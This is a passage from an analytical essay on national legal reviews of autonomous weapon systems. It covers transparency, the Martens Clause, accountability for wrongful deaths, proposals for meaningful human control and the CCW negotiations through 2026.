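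Secrecy is partly a choice, as the Netherlands has shown. Its advisory commission on weapons was set up in 1978 but did not publish its opinions until a review of the old files began in 2019. The commission then advised the defence minister to release almost all of them, and the government now posts new opinions on its website whenever possible. J.F.R. Boddens Hosang, the commission's secretary, explains the policy in the Lieber Institute's *Transparency and the Experience of the Netherlands* (2024). Officials remove commercial secrets and sensitive military details, and can put classified information in a separate annex. Boddens Hosang believes the benefits of publishing "far outweigh any concerns or hesitations".

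Redactions to the review of an AWS could remove what an outsider most needs to judge it, such as the conditions in which the software fails, because that information would also help an enemy defeat the weapon. Readers could still find weak legal reasoning in published opinions, and states without a review procedure could use the opinions as a model. A parliamentary committee or an independent auditor with security clearance could examine the test results.

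Three expert meetings have encouraged governments to be more open with one another. Before the first, in Sydney in March 2023, researchers read a decade of states' submissions to the CCW talks. Sanders and Cavdarski report that the researchers found "little nuance or development" in positions on legal reviews. Participants at the meeting expanded 18 discussion points from this work into 30 elements of possible good practice. According to The Strategist's *I, Killer Robot*, they concluded that greater transparency was key to making legal reviews universal.

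At the second meeting, in 2024, government experts described how their countries review AWS and other military AI, and discussed the security of these systems and the role of industry. The eight participating states were Australia, New Zealand, Norway, Singapore, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them were among the nine countries whose review procedures SIPRI (2017) had described in a compendium, and Australia was also known to conduct reviews, so most participants already had the practice in place. Wolf and colleagues called the participants "like-minded" and acknowledged that the practice remained "far from universal".

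After the governments' presentations, the 2025 meeting in Geneva turned to work by the ICRC, civil society and academics to support national reviews. According to *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the meeting's stated aim was to improve practice through voluntary sharing. Such exchanges can show that a government has a procedure and has thought about autonomy, but it is harder to establish whether the government applies the procedure strictly.

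A government could provide better evidence without revealing any weapon's weaknesses by publishing how many AWS its reviewers approved, restricted and rejected each year. The numbers restricted and rejected would be the most informative, because Buchan's answer to the limits of testing works only if reviewers are willing to restrict or reject weapons.

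## Ethical and accountability concerns and the limits of legal review

Even a strict reviewer needs a legal reason to reject a weapon under Article 36. In their other writings, Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders mostly keep to questions of law and treat ethics as a reason a state may choose to demand more than the law does. Accountability is partly within the scope of the review, because Copeland made it an element of his functional review.

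### The objection to lawful killing

Suppose an AWS never breaks a targeting rule. It attacks only combatants, recognises every attempt to surrender and holds its fire whenever the expected civilian harm would be excessive. It finds an enemy soldier bathing alone in a river, with a rifle on the bank, and kills him. The attack is lawful because he is a combatant who has not surrendered. A human sniper could also lawfully shoot him but might decide not to.

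People who object to AWS in principle think this killing wrongs the soldier because nobody decided that he should die. A commander chose an area, a period and a target profile, and the weapon's sensor readings of the soldier matched the profile. IHL permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but seldom obliges them to, which leaves room for mercy that a machine does not have. Horowitz, in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, treats whether it is inherently wrong to delegate life-and-death decisions to machines as a separate question from whether the weapons work and whether people can be accountable for them.

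Better test results would not answer this objection, because they would show that the weapon had correctly identified a combatant, which the objector already accepts.

One weakness of the objection is that an artillery crew that shells a map reference also kills soldiers nobody has looked at, and few people regard those deaths as a special kind of wrong. The objector can reply that an officer at least chose that place at that moment. But a commander who sends an AWS to search one trench for ten minutes has chosen almost as precisely, so the objection is stronger against weapons that search a wide area for hours. And if the AWS would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would, anyone who holds the objection absolutely has to accept that more civilians will die so that the army can respect the dignity of enemy combatants.

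Reviewers can treat some moral concerns as legal questions. Buchan thinks they should consider human rights law as well as IHL, although he calls the relationship between the two "tricky and contested". Human rights law matters most away from the battlefield. According to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), using AWS against people in law enforcement would probably be incompatible with human rights law, which allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A reviewer could raise this if a government planned to lend its army's drones to its border police. Human rights law is much less help to the soldier in the river, because IHL generally allows attacks on combatants without requiring that force be a last resort.

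### Whether public conscience is a legal test

The Martens Clause might also bring ethical concerns into legal review, since it refers to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. On one view, the clause imposes an independent duty, so a reviewer must reject a weapon that violates these standards even if it breaks no other rule. For this view, Buchan cites Judges Shahabuddeen and Weeramantry, who dissented from the International Court of Justice's 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. He accepts that this reading would have a "powerful constraining effect" on weapons that target people autonomously.

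But Buchan thinks state practice does not support it, and he treats the clause as an "interpretative device" for reading other rules. His evidence includes a 2015 statement by the United States to a CCW meeting that the clause "is not a rule of international law that prohibits any particular weapon".

An aid to interpretation is useful only when a rule's meaning is unclear. For example, attackers must do everything feasible to verify a target, and the principles of humanity might be a reason to read this rule as requiring a person to check the weapon's video feed, if it has one. But once everyone agrees that the bather is a combatant and that nobody else is at risk, there is little left to interpret, so only the free-standing duty could make that strike unlawful.

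Such a duty would be hard to apply, because a reviewer would have to work out what public conscience requires and whose conscience counts. Opinion polls and votes at the United Nations might be evidence, but the law has no agreed way of weighing them. A government could also argue that the clause covers only cases that other rules leave open, and that the targeting rules already cover AWS. But the government statements that Buchan cites come from the United States and the United Kingdom, two military powers with good reason to prefer a narrow reading. His view is still the better guide to what reviewers will do, since they work for governments.

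The CCW expert group did not resolve the dispute in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft on which it had provisionally reached consensus by December of that year. The draft repeats the wording of the Martens Clause shortly after a provision that IHL applies fully to AWS, but does not specify whether reviewers should use the clause as a test.

A state can avoid the problem by adopting an ethical policy. In Articles of War, Copeland allows the functional review to include national policy on ethical risk. A government could decide that its AWS will never attack people, and tell reviewers to reject any weapon whose target profile represents a person. That policy would protect the soldier in the river only from that government's weapons, and a later minister could withdraw it without changing any law.

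### Who answers for a death

Suppose the reviewer approved the vehicle-mounted gun for low speed and good weather, the only conditions in which it reliably recognises civilians, but an officer sends it out at full speed in a storm and it kills a family. Surviving relatives may ask who was responsible for the attack, whether a court could convict that person, and whether the state must answer for the deaths. The review mainly helps establish who was responsible.

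Copeland's method calls for a record of the lines of human responsibility, which could name the posts that approve the target profile, activate the gun, watch over it and authorise software updates. Together with the limits on speed and weather, this record would show that the officer departed from the approved use and that the developers did not. In *Evaluating the capacity for 'meaningful human control' in weapon review processes*, the campaign group Article 36 (2017) also wants reviewers to check that someone is accountable for the technical performance of the system and its components. That would matter if the officer had obeyed the limits but a faulty sensor had wrongly indicated clear skies.

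Naming an officer as accountable does not establish that blaming them would be fair. Moyes worried about commanders who are formally accountable for things they could not reasonably control, and a review could make this worse by putting their names on file. The campaign group's 2017 paper would partly address this by having the reviewer examine what the commander will know and be able to do. This includes whether the commander can switch the system off or change its limits once it is active, and whether it reports enough for the commander to judge if it should continue. A commander who receives only the gun's position has too little information to make that judgment, so naming one would mostly provide someone to blame.

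Whether the officer is criminally liable depends above all on the officer's state of mind. The Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, requires intent and knowledge unless another rule provides otherwise. The officer did not mean to kill the family and may not have known they would die. The tribunal that tried Galić accepted recklessness for the crime of attacking civilians, and under that standard a disregarded warning about storms could be strong evidence. A commander can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates, but a gun cannot commit a crime, so this rule applies only if a human subordinate committed one.

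A review can also help the defence. If the officer had kept to every limit and the software failed anyway, the favourable review would be a good reason to think the officer had acted reasonably, and there might be no one to convict. The same is true when a human pilot makes an honest mistake, so the lack of a conviction is not always a failure of justice. The lack of a conviction is more troubling when a death results from many small decisions by developers, testers and commanders, none of them criminal.

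*Accountability for the Taking of Human Life with LAWS in War*, an essay on lethal autonomous weapons, proposes "imputed accountability" for cases that no individual can fully answer for. It starts from the ethical premise that whenever a weapon kills someone, people should be able to hold another person accountable. A reviewer could identify in advance which office would be accountable, but lawmakers would have to decide what that accountability involves.

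The state may be responsible even if no individual is guilty of a crime. Article 91 of Additional Protocol I makes a party to a conflict responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Survivors of an attack would still have to show a violation. A civilian's death in an attack is not automatically one, so a state that respected every restriction but killed a family through an unforeseeable error could owe the survivors nothing under this rule. The weapon's legal review file would be valuable evidence of what the state knew, if the survivors could obtain it. They would also need a court with jurisdiction over the state, which a legal review cannot provide.

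The CCW experts dealt with accountability separately from legal reviews in their December 2025 draft. Under the draft, states and individuals remain responsible because accountability "cannot be transferred to machines", and states must have effective internal means of investigating incidents that may involve violations. Such an investigation might well identify the officer who ignored the storm warning, but it would not change what a prosecutor has to prove.

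### A separate duty of human control

In its 2016 briefing paper, the campaign group Article 36 argued that national reviews were an insufficient response to AWS. Reviewers apply existing law, which had no agreed rule on how much human control a weapon must allow. States with different legal cultures could therefore accept different degrees of autonomy, and one approval could become a precedent for the next. Only states thinking of acquiring the weapons would make the decision, although the consequences would reach other countries. The group considered it inappropriate for small teams made up largely of lawyers to make what was effectively a decision about the future of warfare.

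The paper also pointed to a lack of evidence that reviews had kept problematic weapons out of service. This only weakly supports its case, since a government that rejects a weapon in secret leaves no public evidence.

By 2017 the campaign group was proposing to combine the two approaches. States would accept a legal duty to ensure "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, and national reviews would be one means of fulfilling it. The group's main legal argument concerns the word "attack", which it fears autonomy will encourage states to stretch. A commander has to apply the targeting rules to each attack. If a drone searches one field for ten minutes, the commander can think about that field. If a week of strikes across a province counted as one attack, the commander would make a single judgement before it began. The targeting rules would still apply, but they would constrain the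 commander much less. A reviewer who tested the drone's compliance without asking what counts as an attack would miss this change.

The ICRC has long supported legal reviews, but in 2015 it told the CCW's members that fundamental questions about the human role in using force could not be left "solely" to them. Its 2026 working paper proposes banning AWS that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. It would also restrict other AWS to targeting military objectives by nature, such as tanks and radars, partly because a civilian bus carrying soldiers may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes it. The ICRC wants these rules in addition to existing IHL, and says a text without them would do too little about the specific risks of AWS.

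Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders have a good reply about the bus. A functional review could establish that the system cannot detect the change of use, and the reviewer could then rely on existing law to rule out attacks on buses. This would produce the result the ICRC wants, at least in a state that reviews its weapons carefully. A duty of human control would not be easy to apply either. The campaign group acknowledges that its questions for reviewers do not clearly separate sufficient from insufficient control, so they leave much the same gap as Copeland's method, which has no threshold for legal risk.

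The main disagreement is about an AWS that always complies with existing law. Copeland holds that the reviewer must determine how much human control is needed to ensure legality, which might be very little for such a weapon. Under the campaign group's proposal, the weapon would be unlawful unless a person had meaningful control over each attack. The claim that existing law is suited to regulating AWS is convincing if the worry is that armies will break that law, but it does not address the objection that existing law permits too much. No improvement in testing would resolve that objection. Liivoja's later view, that states can have both reviews and new rules, is easier to reconcile with it.

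### The CCW negotiations

Under the December 2025 draft, states "should" conduct legal reviews of AWS, and the experts encouraged them to exchange practices voluntarily. States should also review modifications that significantly affect a weapon's anticipated effects or how it identifies, selects and engages targets. This requirement is closer to Buchan's rule on material changes than to continuous review. The experts put "due regard for ethical considerations" in the part on human control and kept the test for reviews purely legal.

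The Stop Killer Robots coalition (2026) told delegates in March that Article 36 already required legal reviews. The coalition wanted this part of the draft to become the basis for binding rules.

One paragraph in the December draft would have required states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring or transferring AWS that cannot be used lawfully, making the consequences of a failed review explicit. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript from the group's last session, records why the chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening existing obligations. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal.

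The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Hours earlier, according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey had listed the paragraph on legal reviews among those that used "must". Turkey is not a party to Additional Protocol I, and it agreed on the understanding that each state would conduct reviews only in accordance with its own obligations. It also denied that the references to human control created any standard beyond existing IHL. If other governments outside the Protocol read the report the same way, the stronger verb "must" gives them no new duty.

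The report's definition of an AWS could still affect what states have to review. It covers weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Aurel Sari, writing in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points out that a sensor or a data-processing program might need a review under Article 36 merely because it could contribute to targeting. In a network, the sensors and computers that contribute may change from one strike to the next, so a reviewer may not know in advance which combination to test. The campaign group recognized part of this problem in 2017, when it called for a new review whenever a remotely piloted drone starts receiving instructions from a separate computer system. That approach works for a planned change, but much less well for a network whose parts change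 roles during a battle.

Human Rights Watch complained in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed to launch negotiations at the CCW's review conference in November, but did not succeed. On 21 November the conference agreed to work out a possible accord by 2028, but did not commit to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any country can block a stronger result, and activists accused Russia and the United States, among others, of doing so.

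Whether an international agreement on autonomous weapons is binding matters a great deal to reviewers, because Article 36 does not require them to apply rules that their state has not accepted as law. If a treaty banned autonomous weapons that target people, a reviewer in a state that had joined it would have to reject such a weapon regardless of its test results, and would not need to consider public conscience. A non-binding agreement would leave that decision to national policy, as it is now.
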